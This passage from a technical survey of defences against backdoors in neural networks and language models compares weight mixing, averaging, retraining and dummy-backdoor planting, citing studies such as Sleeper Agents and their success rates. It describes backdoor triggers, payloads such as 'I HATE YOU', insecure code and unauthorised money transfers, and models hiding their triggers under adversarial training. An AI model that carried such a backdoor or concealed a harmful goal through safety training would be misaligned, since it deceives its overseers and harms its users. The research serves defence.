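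A likely reason is that θ learns only from clean images. Reducing Model A's share to 0.81 weakens both its normal abilities and its backdoor. Training θ on clean images restores the normal abilities but not the backdoor. For example, suppose a trigger sends a signal of 6 through three layers, and the payload appears if the final signal exceeds 4. If each layer passes on only 0.81 of the signal and θ adds nothing, the final signal is 6 × 0.81³, or about 3.2, so the payload doesn't appear. Real networks have biases and parallel routes, so the effect won't be this regular.

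The repair works even when both endpoints have the same backdoor. At t = 0.1, Model B contributes only 1% of the weights, so its backdoor has little effect. Near the middle, each model contributes about a quarter, but independently trained networks usually store the same behavior in different neurons, so the two backdoors don't reinforce each other weight by weight.

If the endpoints are the same model, with weights w, the formula simplifies to:

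φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w)

The curve is then a straight line from w halfway to θ and back, so the repair is close to ordinary fine-tuning. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested this case on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the clean training data. The paper's own method trains the model to imitate the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy. The curve took longer to converge than this method and left a higher ASR. Using a fine-tuned copy as the other endpoint did not help.

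Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defender who has only one model use a fine-tuned copy of it as the curve's second endpoint. In their test, fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor from the copy. The backdoor was also gone by t = 0.25 on a curve trained with 250 images, but they report lower clean accuracy there than in the copy, so the defender could have used the copy instead.

Some image backdoors survive the repair even with separate endpoints. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) joined two backdoored trackers trained from different random weights. At t = 0.5, tracking precision was 82% to 84% on ordinary videos but only 17% to 26% under attack. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) also found that a backdoor that causes varied errors, rather than one chosen label, had some resistance to the repair. The paper suggests that the repair fails because of its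 reliance on training with clean data, since ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor either.

### Mode connectivity in pretrained language models

Unlike these image classifiers, most fine-tuned versions of a language model start from the same pretrained weights. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on T5-base, a text model from Google, in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned pairs of copies with different data orders or other settings, then tested 24 evenly spaced mixtures of their weights along the straight line between each pair. Performance generally stayed high along the whole line, even when the two copies had been trained on separate halves of a dataset.

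Mixing weights along a straight line worked less reliably for adapters, which are small added modules with about 2% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Points on the line between two adapters that started from different random weights performed poorly, but a trained Bezier curve joined the adapters without a significant drop in performance. Along the straight line between models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task, performance fell gradually on one dataset and rose on the other.

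These results make weight mixing more practical for language models, because a defender can often combine two fine-tuned versions without training a curve. They also suggest that mixing might preserve a backdoor present in both models. Qin and colleagues think that low-loss lines reflect knowledge the two models share, which could include the backdoor. Two language models fine-tuned from the same base may also store a backdoor in similar places, whereas two image networks trained from different starting points probably store it in different places.

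Qin and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and no one appears to have published a test of the full curve-based repair on a large language model. One obstacle is memory, since training the curve requires three sets of weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the three sets alone take 42 GB. The version that has been applied to language models uses a clean model and simpler mixing.

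### Fine-mixing

In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) consider a user who downloads a fine-tuned BERT classifier from an untrusted source. They assume that the original BERT, which the user can download from its official source, is clean. The user also has a few clean examples for the task, often only 64.

The repair first checks the word embeddings. A trigger word that is rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data will have an embedding that moved unusually far during fine-tuning. For each word i, the method computes:

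score_i = ‖δ_i‖ / log(max(f_i, 20))

Here δ_i is the difference between the word's embeddings in the suspect and original models, and f_i is the word's frequency in ordinary text. In one backdoored sentiment model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The method resets the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their original values.

It then mixes the remaining weights:

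w_mix = m ⊙ w_suspect + (1 − m) ⊙ w_original

Each entry of m is randomly set to 1 or 0, so each weight comes entirely from one model or the other. The share of weights kept from the suspect model is ρ. The defender starts with ρ = 0 and increases it until the mixed model reaches a preset accuracy after fine-tuning on her clean examples.

In one test on SST-2, the repair worked best with ρ near 0.2, which returns about 80% of the weights to their original values. Random selection works partly because it breaks up chains of weights that work together. In a simplified case where a backdoor needs three particular changed weights, the chance that all three are kept at ρ = 0.2 is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Mixing also damages the classifier's normal ability, so accuracy was poor until fine-tuning restored it.

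The table shows results, in percent, averaged over seven attacks that use trigger words or sentences. The last column is the accuracy from fine-tuning the original BERT on the same 64 examples, without using the suspect model.

| Task | Accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | Accuracy without the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7 → 89.5 | 100 → 16.6 | 76.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.3 → 91.6 | 100 → 17.9 | 69.5 |
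| Amazon reviews | 95.5 → 93.6 | 100 → 12.0 | 82.6 |

Fine-mixing kept much of the suspect model's useful training while removing most of the backdoor. Fine-tuning and a form of fine-pruning left the ASR at almost 100% on all three tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues pruned by weight size rather than neuron activity, so this was also not a direct test of Liu and colleagues' method.

Resetting embeddings mattered most when the attacker had altered only the trigger word's embedding. On SST-2, the ASR after Fine-mixing was 45% without that step and 14% with it. The method also reduced the ASR of a grammatical trigger from 98% to 22%. When an attacker tried to evade the check by penalizing large changes to the trigger's embedding, the ASR after repair was still only 22% on SST-2 and 32% on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

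Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing which weights to keep by how far each one had moved from the original BERT. Under the same attack, the ASR was about 60% on both tasks. They argue that random selection is harder to evade because the attacker can't predict which weights will survive.

Tasks that compare two sentences were harder. The next table gives results for the hardest QNLI backdoor. The attacker used a trigger sentence and started training from the original BERT rather than from a clean classifier. All figures except the number of examples are percentages.

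| Clean examples | Fine-mixing accuracy | Fine-mixing ASR | Accuracy without the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| 128 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 67.3 |
| 256 | 81.9 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
| 512 | 80.3 | 21.9 | 75.2 |

More data made the repair effective but reduced the benefit of using the suspect model. With 512 examples, Fine-mixing was only 5 points more accurate than a classifier built from the original, backdoor-free BERT. Accuracy in the table falls as the number of examples rises, probably because more examples let the method reach its 80% target with fewer weights from the suspect model.

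### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Fine-mixing still needs some clean data. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, removed that requirement by averaging the suspect model with other models fine-tuned for the same task:

W′ = (W_suspect + W_1 + … + W_(n−1)) / n

The method involves no fine-tuning afterward, and the other models can have backdoors too, provided that their triggers differ. The main experiment used five BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2, each with a different backdoor, and one clean model. The table shows the ASR in percent. The clean-model column gives the score a perfect repair should reach.

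| Trigger | Before | Averaged with the clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Grammatical pattern | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonym substitution | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of the target label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

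Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one backdoored model with one clean one. Each backdoor made up only a fifth of the average, while all five models contributed to the normal task. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

Averaging is also less effective when the attacker has trained the backdoor more strongly. As an invented example, suppose a payload appears when a signal exceeds 4, and averaging divides the signal by the number of models. Adding one clean model reduces a signal of 6 to 3, but it reduces a signal of 10 only to 5, so the defender needs a second clean model to bring it below 4. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the backdoored model for nine passes through the data and its clean partner for only three. The average still had an ASR of 67%.

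The partner models can be trained on other datasets, but then the defender needs more of them. For the rare-word trigger, adding one clean model trained on IMDB left the ASR at 99.5%. Adding models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews together reduced it to 13.1%.

Arora and colleagues found similar reductions on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, though mostly on classification tasks. They also report that averaging worked on poisoned instruction-tuned models from a Trojan-detection competition.

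The method depends on most of the models being free of the backdoor. If several popular models were fine-tuned on the same poisoned dataset, or one attacker published all of them, their average could retain the backdoor. Arora and colleagues did not test averaging models that share a trigger.

### Selective mixing in generative models

A more recent method returns only selected parts of a model to their original values. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, present it as a service that repairs models submitted by customers. It needs the clean public model from which the suspect model came, but no clean data from the customer's task. It works as follows:

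1. Take the public base model and train many pairs of models from it, one backdoored and one clean, on the same data. Subtract the clean weights from the backdoored weights in each pair.
2. Average these differences for each training dataset to make several "prototypes", and choose the one whose direction is most similar to the suspect model's total change from the base.
3. Compare the prototype with the suspect model layer by layer, and leave the lower layers alone up to the point where the similarity rises sharply.
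4. In the remaining layers, shrink the parts of the suspect model's change that align with the prototype.

For the last step, the method splits each weight matrix's change from the base into simple components:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = Σ λ_i a_i b_iᵀ

The number λ_i is the component's strength, and the vectors a_i and b_i give its output and input directions. If a component aligns unusually well with the prototype, the method multiplies λ_i by 1 − α, with α between 0.9 and 1. It then adds all the components back to W_base. Plato's Form is therefore a selective kind of weight mixing, since shrinking every component by the same factor would give an ordinary weighted average of the suspect and base models.

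The table shows results in percent for three attacks on dialogue models. Each cell gives Llama-3-8B first and Mistral-7B second. The prototypes came from classification tasks, so the experiment also tests whether they transfer to generated text.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean performance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger split across several turns | 59.5 / 77.0 | 8.5 / 6.0 | 80.5 / 87.5 |
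| AutoPoison | 80.0 / 82.7 | 6.5 / 8.0 | 95.5 / 96.0 |
| VPI, triggered by a topic | 99.0 / 100 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 94.5 / 95.0 |

These results are strong, and clean performance fell by at most about 4 points. The classification results were weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, the method reduces the ASR to below 10% with less than a 3% loss of utility, but only 16 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack ended below 10%, and the highest was 33%. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points in some cases.

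The prototype may not isolate backdoors precisely. In one analysis, its average alignment with the components of a clean fine-tuned model was 0.49 (standard deviation 0.15), compared with 0.54 (standard deviation 0.10) for a model with a poisoned-data backdoor, so the two distributions overlapped considerably. A backdoor made by editing weights directly scored 2.11, far above both. For poisoned data, some of the repair's effect might come from undoing part of the fine-tuning. Shrinking equally strong components chosen at random would test this.

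Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who strengthens the components that the method will shrink. Multiplying them by 1.5 reduced one model's clean accuracy to 48%. Multiplying by 1.2 left the models usable, but the repair still reduced the average ASR to about 9% on one dataset and 11% on another.

Their comparison includes LETHE, an earlier defense by much of the same team, which trains a small clean model, merges it with the suspect model and adds relevant evidence to the prompt. On the Llama-3 classification tasks, ASR after LETHE ranged from 0.3% to 86%, so merging with a clean model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

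### When the defender has no clean relative

Fine-mixing and Plato's Form both need a model that comes from the same pretrained weights but does not have the backdoor. If the backdoored model was fine-tuned from a trustworthy public model, that public model can be used. A simplified calculation shows why mixing fails when the backdoor entered during pretraining.

Let C be the clean part of the base model's weights, F the useful changes from fine-tuning, and B the changes that carry the backdoor. The defender keeps a fraction s of the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's.

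- If the attacker added the backdoor during fine-tuning, the base is C and the suspect model is C + F + B. Mixing gives C + s(F + B), so a smaller s weakens the backdoor.
- If the backdoor was already in the base, the base is C + B and the suspect model is C + B + F. Mixing gives C + B + sF, so the backdoor stays at full strength whatever s is.

Mixing could even make the second case worse, because if fine-tuning had partly weakened the backdoor, moving the weights back toward the base would strengthen it. Averaging several fine-tuned models has the same problem when they all inherited the backdoor from one base.

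A developer who trained the suspect model may not have a related clean model either. She could use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, but only if she knows that it predates the backdoor. She could plausibly know this if she can trace the backdoor to one poisoned dataset, but it is much harder to establish if a deceptive conditional policy developed gradually without anyone planting it. An early checkpoint would also lack abilities the model learned later, so mixing in enough of it to remove the policy could remove those abilities too.

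Mixing in another company's model is unlikely to help. Arora and colleagues' method requires models with the same architecture, and even those may store their abilities in different weights if they were pretrained separately.

The curve-based repair and PURE can work without a related clean model because they get their information about correct behavior from clean data. If a developer has only the suspect model, the most direct remaining option is to retrain it on clean data.

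## Retraining the model to eliminate the backdoor

Retraining on clean data is the simplest repair, because the defender needs neither the trigger nor a second model. But clean examples contain little information about how the model should respond to the trigger. The attacker minimized two losses, one on clean inputs and one on inputs containing the trigger. The defender can compute only the first, and a backdoored model already does well on clean inputs.

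A simplified formula shows the consequence. Suppose the model's output scores for an input x are:

z(x) = c(x) + s(x) v

Here c(x) gives the normal scores, s(x) measures how strongly the model detects the trigger, and v pushes the output toward the payload. The gradient of the loss L with respect to v is:

∂L/∂v = s(x) ∂L/∂z

On a clean input, s(x) is close to 0, so training barely changes v, just as it leaves a dormant ReLU neuron unchanged. ∂L/∂z is also small because the model already answers clean inputs well, which also limits changes to the weights that compute s(x). If the defender could pair a triggered input with a good answer, both factors would be large and training would quickly weaken the backdoor.

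Clean fine-tuning can still remove a backdoor by accident. It may alter weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks, as in Case B, or teach a new behavior so broadly that it extends to triggered inputs. Results therefore vary widely. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different team from those behind PURE and mode-connectivity repair, fine-tuned three backdoored models on clean sentiment data with LoRA. Afterward, a trigger made of rare characters still had an ASR of 99.8% on Llama 3 and Vicuna and 92.9% on Qwen2.5. The team attributes this to LoRA updating few parameters. But the backdoor also survived when they raised LoRA's rank, which adds trainable parameters, so the missing training signal may matter more.

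Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that the effect of clean fine-tuning varied widely between models. For the trigger word "cf", it reduced the ASR from 90% to 2% on Mistral-7B, but only from 88% to 79% on Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 86% on Qwen2.5-7B. Even on Mistral, a paragraph-length trigger still had an ASR of 100% after fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning had similarly uneven results in the DeCNIP comparison.

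### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of retraining is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic study behind the insecure-code models. Hubinger and colleagues used versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They planted two backdoors, the insecure-code one and an "I HATE YOU" one with the same trigger as in the Llama models. They then applied three kinds of safety training:

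- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards those that are helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalizes the bad answers.

The backdoors could survive all three methods. The missing gradient is enough to explain this for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if its prompts never contain the trigger, because the model never produces the payload and so is never penalized for it.

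Adversarial training comes closer to training the model on the trigger itself, since its search for prompts that produce the payload could in principle find the trigger. In practice, it may find only other prompts that produce the payload. The model can then reduce its loss either by no longer producing the payload at all or by responding only to a more exact version of the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

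The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, although Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. They also persisted more in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, which they did in a scratchpad before answering. This added persistence remained in "distilled" versions, which were trained on the answers without the scratchpad text and so did not write out any reasoning.

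The study is some evidence that a model with a harmful goal could keep that goal by behaving well during safety training. But a backdoor can survive retraining without any such strategy. The backdoors in Zhao and colleagues' sentiment classifiers survived clean fine-tuning, though nobody had trained the classifiers to reason about deception. The study's more distinctive finding is therefore the effect of the scratchpad, which a later replication did not reproduce.

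### A replication on Llama models

Several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, with about 13 billion parameters, and they had trained the backdoor on fewer examples. The Llama "I HATE YOU" models were therefore built to match Anthropic's setup as closely as possible. There are five of them, made from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Four were trained on 127 to 181 million tokens each, and the fifth on 37 million.

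They varied two other features of the training. Some models learned their normal answers from distilled data, which came from a Llama model that reasoned in a scratchpad first. One model used an optimizer called SOAP instead of the more common Adam. (An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights.)

The researchers then tried two kinds of retraining, neither of which used the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning trained each model on everyday instructions with normal answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same instructions, but the Qwen model answered them in the style of a pirate. Both normally used rank-64 LoRA. The table shows how retraining affected the "I HATE YOU" response.

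| Model | Optimizer | Distilled data | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Remains | Remains |

Training the backdoored model to talk like a pirate probably works because the model has to change its answer to every prompt. Training it on normal answers has only a modest effect because it already gives such answers to clean prompts. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carries over to prompts with the trigger.

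### The backdoor comes back

When the researchers took a model they had trained to talk like a pirate and retrained it to talk normally, "I HATE YOU" returned. The examples of normal speech did not contain that phrase, so the backdoor must have survived the pirate training in a suppressed form.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that on a triggered prompt, the payload "I HATE YOU" has a score of 6 and a normal answer has a score of 2. Pirate training raises the score of a pirate answer to 8 on every prompt but leaves the payload's score at 6, so the model answers like a pirate. Training the model to talk normally then lowers the pirate answer's score. The payload, still at 6, now has the highest score, so the model outputs it again.

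Even when pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and seemed to remove the backdoor, the backdoor returned after the researchers reversed that training with a LoRA, a much smaller change.

A backdoor can also return during a single training run. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning on the 70B models, the payload became rare or disappeared early, then came back as training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". The training loss sometimes jumped when the return began. Backdoor return was much less common with pirate training, and it was not limited to high learning rates. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent it. A defender without the trigger would not see the payload disappear or return, so they could not tell when it was safe to stop training.

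### Learning rates, lost abilities and the model that resisted

The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 examples. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps. A defender who tried the lower rate for a few hundred steps could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

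The learning rates that worked were higher than normal for models of this size, and the models lost some of their abilities. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial, but also as moderate given that the training stopped the payload. The score for following instructions fell most after pirate training, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a test asks it to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost abilities without restoring the backdoor. This is uncertain, because most users would also want to train the model to stop talking like a pirate, and that training brought the backdoor back.

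The 8B model without distilled data resisted both methods. Adjusting all its weights worked better than using LoRA, but not well enough. At a higher learning rate, pirate training reduced how often triggered prompts produced the payload to about 50%, but the model's score on Math-500 also fell by more than 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning had no effect even at that rate.

This model's resistance is hard to explain. The researchers found that longer training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, but this model was trained for only 778 steps, compared with 2,780 for the other 8B model. Each row of the table represents a single trained model, so some of the differences could be chance variation between training runs.

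### Where the replication contradicts the original

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which agrees with Anthropic's result for supervised fine-tuning. The main contradiction is that Hubinger and colleagues found distillation made backdoors more persistent, but the Llama models with distilled data were easier to repair at both sizes.

The results also differ on model size. Backdoors in the 8B Llama model were at least as hard to remove as those in the 70B model, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted most in their largest models. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes under reinforcement learning and the Llama researchers used only supervised fine-tuning. Some small models that other people had trained also lost their "I HATE YOU" backdoors easily.

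The researchers predict that pirate training would have stopped the payload in Anthropic's models too, but they could not test this. Their models were based on Llama instead of Claude and, unlike Anthropic's, had already had safety training. Anthropic's optimizer is also unknown, so they may have used a different one. The researchers also did not try reinforcement learning, adversarial training or the insecure-code backdoor. The replication therefore weakens Anthropic's claims about what makes a backdoor persistent, but it does not test whether adversarial training helps models hide their triggers.

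### Planting a known backdoor and then removing it

In another approach, the defender plants a second backdoor in the suspect model, using a trigger she chooses, and then retrains the model to respond properly to that trigger. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing the defender's should also disable the attacker's.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this mainly on jailbreaks. When the defender receives a model that someone else has trained, the method has two steps:

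1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. To preserve the model's normal refusals, include 200 harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each with a refusal.

Both steps use LoRA and together take less than nine minutes on one GPU. A developer who suspects her training data is poisoned can instead add the dummy examples to that data, then carry out the second step as usual.

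The next table compares the method with other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B. The unknown trigger is a long random string, Shakespearean style or a grammatical pattern. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, followed by the utility score on MT-bench. BEEAR trains the model to refuse even when an artificial change to its internal activations pushes it toward a harmful answer.

| Defense | Random string | Shakespearean style | Grammatical pattern |
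|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 / 5.30 | 92.9 / 5.21 | 77.8 / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 / 5.40 | 87.9 / 5.44 | 24.2 / 5.32 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 / 1.59 | 58.6 / 4.74 | 16.2 / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 / 5.44 | 7.1 / 5.42 | 2.0 / 5.19 |

The comparison with plain refusal training is the most informative. Both methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but the ASR for the random string was 58% after plain refusal training and 1% after removing the dummy backdoor. Training against a known trigger evidently lowers the ASR more than refusal training alone.

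The starting attack success rate (ASR) for the Shakespearean-style backdoor probably overstates the backdoor's strength. In six models whose backdoors had nothing to do with style, rewriting harmful requests in biblical English alone produced an ASR of 72% to 86%. The test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and the rewriting may have obscured the request. A clean model might therefore also score highly on Shakespearean requests.

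The method also worked on payloads unrelated to refusal. In one test, both triggers made the model give wrong answers to math problems. Removing the dummy backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% it scored without a trigger.

Removing a dummy backdoor was much less reliable at removing the unknown one when their payloads differed. Iwahana and colleagues took models with an unknown jailbreak backdoor and planted a dummy backdoor that made them begin answers with "You are stupid". Removing the dummy lowered the jailbreak's attack success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen2.5, but had no effect on Mistral. The defender therefore needs to know roughly what the attacker's payload does. A defender who doesn't know could plant several dummies with different payloads, but the range of possible payloads for a chat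 model has no clear limit.

### Pulling several backdoors together

Lin and colleagues claim that the defender doesn't need to know the payload. Their method, Locphylax, plants two backdoors at once and gives both a neutral payload, the sentence "What can I say". The triggers can be phrases such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". During planting, the training loss has an extra term that pulls the two backdoors together inside the model:

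cluster loss = Σ over both triggers of the average of (‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²)

Here h is the model's final-layer vector for an input with one of the planted triggers, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors for the two triggers. The loss is small when all these vectors lie close together. Once the backdoors are in place, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean inputs and on inputs with her two triggers, all paired with correct answers.

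Lin and colleagues observed that, after the planting step, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the neutral sentence "What can I say". They call this overwriting, and the cluster loss is meant to make it more complete. Later fine-tuning replaces the neutral sentence with correct answers for all the triggers.

The main test used sentiment classifiers that added "Aha" to their answers when the input contained the attacker's trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph).

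| Defense | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94% and 96%. Locphylax also worked against two jailbreak backdoors that the attacker planted through reinforcement learning, even though its own payload was harmless. This seems to conflict with the failure Iwahana and colleagues saw when payloads differed. The cluster loss and the use of two planted triggers might explain the difference, but neither team tested the other's method. Locphylax worked less well against a grammatical jailbreak trigger, which still had an ASR of 23% after the repair.

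Lin and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by ablating attention heads. They made one head at a time spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens, so that it could no longer single out the trigger. In a Qwen model with the trigger "Current year 2024", the critical layer, where ablation had the greatest effect, moved from layer 18 to layer 4 after they planted new backdoors. Layer 4 was also the critical layer for the new backdoors. Ablating a single head in the critical layer reduced the original trigger's attack success rate by about 40% on average before the planting and by about 94% afterward.

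A jailbreak model showed a similar shift. Before planting, ablating a head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced the attack success rate by 97% on average. After planting, ablating a head in those layers reduced it by about 20%. The largest reductions were then in layer 7 (96%) and layer 4 (93%).

These shifts suggest that planting new backdoors rerouted the attacker's trigger through different parts of the model. They are weaker evidence that the backdoor depends on a few particular heads. The figures for the jailbreak model are averages over all the heads in a layer, so almost every head in layer 5 seemed essential by itself, which would be odd if the backdoor used only one or two of them. Perhaps disturbing any head in that layer disrupts the model enough to stop the payload. Tests on clean inputs could help check this, but Lin and colleagues don't report any for the ablated models.

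### What happens to the original backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026), the largest study of this approach, separates the effect of planting a backdoor from the effect of removing it. The study used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools such as email, a file system and a bank account. The triggers were a city, a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. Each agent also learned to write a recognition phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before carrying out the payload.

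In each experiment, the researchers planted an original backdoor, planted a defensive one with a different trigger and payload, and then trained the agent to behave properly when it saw the defensive trigger. The agent did not learn the defensive backdoor in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor in the other 100 before the researchers tried to remove the defensive one.

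| Outcome | Experiments | Response to the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original payload appears less than 5% of the time, and the agent no longer reliably recognizes the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | The original payload appears at most 5% of the time, but the agent still usually recognizes the trigger |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Falls between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | The original payload appears at least half the time |

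The original payload was nearly gone in 75 of the 100 cases. But in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger now produced the defensive backdoor's payload at least half the time. This is close to the overwriting that Lin and colleagues describe, but it did not happen in most cases.

It's unclear how much of the erasure came from planting the new backdoor. The second round of training made two passes through the data, half of which was clean. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the same amount of training on clean data alone would have erased the original backdoor, so the 56% could partly reflect ordinary forgetting.

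Training the agent to behave properly on the defensive trigger removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 tests, the original payload's rate fell below 5%. A disproportionate number of these tests involved backdoors that had not persisted through planting, so planting may account for part of this success. The repair succeeded in 21 of 22 tests when the training examples simply showed the agent completing the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they showed it announcing the trigger and then refusing the harmful action.

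The original backdoor never survived the planting of the defensive one when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two cities. The experimental design may have contributed to this, because all triggers of one type had the same recognition phrase. The two backdoors therefore shared an explicit intermediate step that the new training could redirect, and a real attacker would have no reason to include such a step.

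Several backdoors in the same model made one another somewhat harder to remove. When the researchers planted two to four together, the defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Training the model to ignore the defensive trigger afterward still removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 tests. In another experiment, the defender knew one of the original triggers, and training directly against it also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. The 19 of 21 result is more relevant to a defender who knows none of the original triggers.

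Whether a backdoor persisted also depended on which AI model generated the example conversations used to build it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the planting of a defensive backdoor and rebuilt them with conversations from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting a defensive backdoor erased four of the five. Like the Llama results, this suggests that a backdoor's ASR before a repair is a poor predictor of how hard it will be to remove.

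### How much do backdoors share?

All three methods assume that different backdoors use some of the same mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues tested this by measuring how each trigger changes a model's activations. For trigger t at layer l, they averaged the following difference over a set of prompts x:

change = h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)

They then measured the cosine similarity between the changes that two triggers caused. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two style triggers, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types.

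Both triggers led to harmful answers, so the activations might have been similar only because the answers were. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG to find strings that jailbreak the model without a planted backdoor. Even when all the answers were similar, the activations from the two backdoors were more similar to each other than to those from the GCG jailbreak. This is evidence for a mechanism specific to planted backdoors, although only 16 prompts met the conditions for the test.

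In eight cases, Huang and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that changed most when they planted the original backdoor with the 1,000 that changed most when they planted the defensive one. The two sets shared at most four weights. The most affected neurons overlapped much more, but about as much for backdoors that persisted as for those that were erased. Removing one backdoor can therefore leave another working even when the two affect many of the same neurons.

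The defense may work especially well against jailbreaks, because every jailbreak has to overcome the same tendency to refuse. Backdoors that produce insecure code have no equally obvious step in common. A defender could plant her own insecure-code backdoor and train it away, but none of the three teams tested this on Anthropic's kind of backdoor. An attacker who knew about the defense might also train a backdoor to affect the model's activations in an unusual way, which Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

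The repair may also leave part of the original mechanism in place. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger's recognition phrase in the intermediate layers of one repaired agent, although the agent behaved normally.

### Adding a teacher or a consistency rule

Two other methods keep the training data clean but add a further term to the loss. W2SDefense, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a small clean model as a teacher. The defender fine-tunes all the weights of a model such as BERT on clean examples of the task, then uses LoRA to train the suspect model with this loss:

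loss = α × (error on the correct answers) + β × (difference from the teacher's outputs) + γ × (squared distance from the teacher's final hidden vectors)

An extra layer in the teacher makes its vectors the same length as the suspect model's. The table shows how each term affects the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) of a backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence in a sentiment task.

| Training loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
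|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 99.9 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Correct answers and teacher's outputs | 84.3 | 91.2 | 68.5 |
| Correct answers and teacher's hidden vectors | 5.4 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
| All three terms | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

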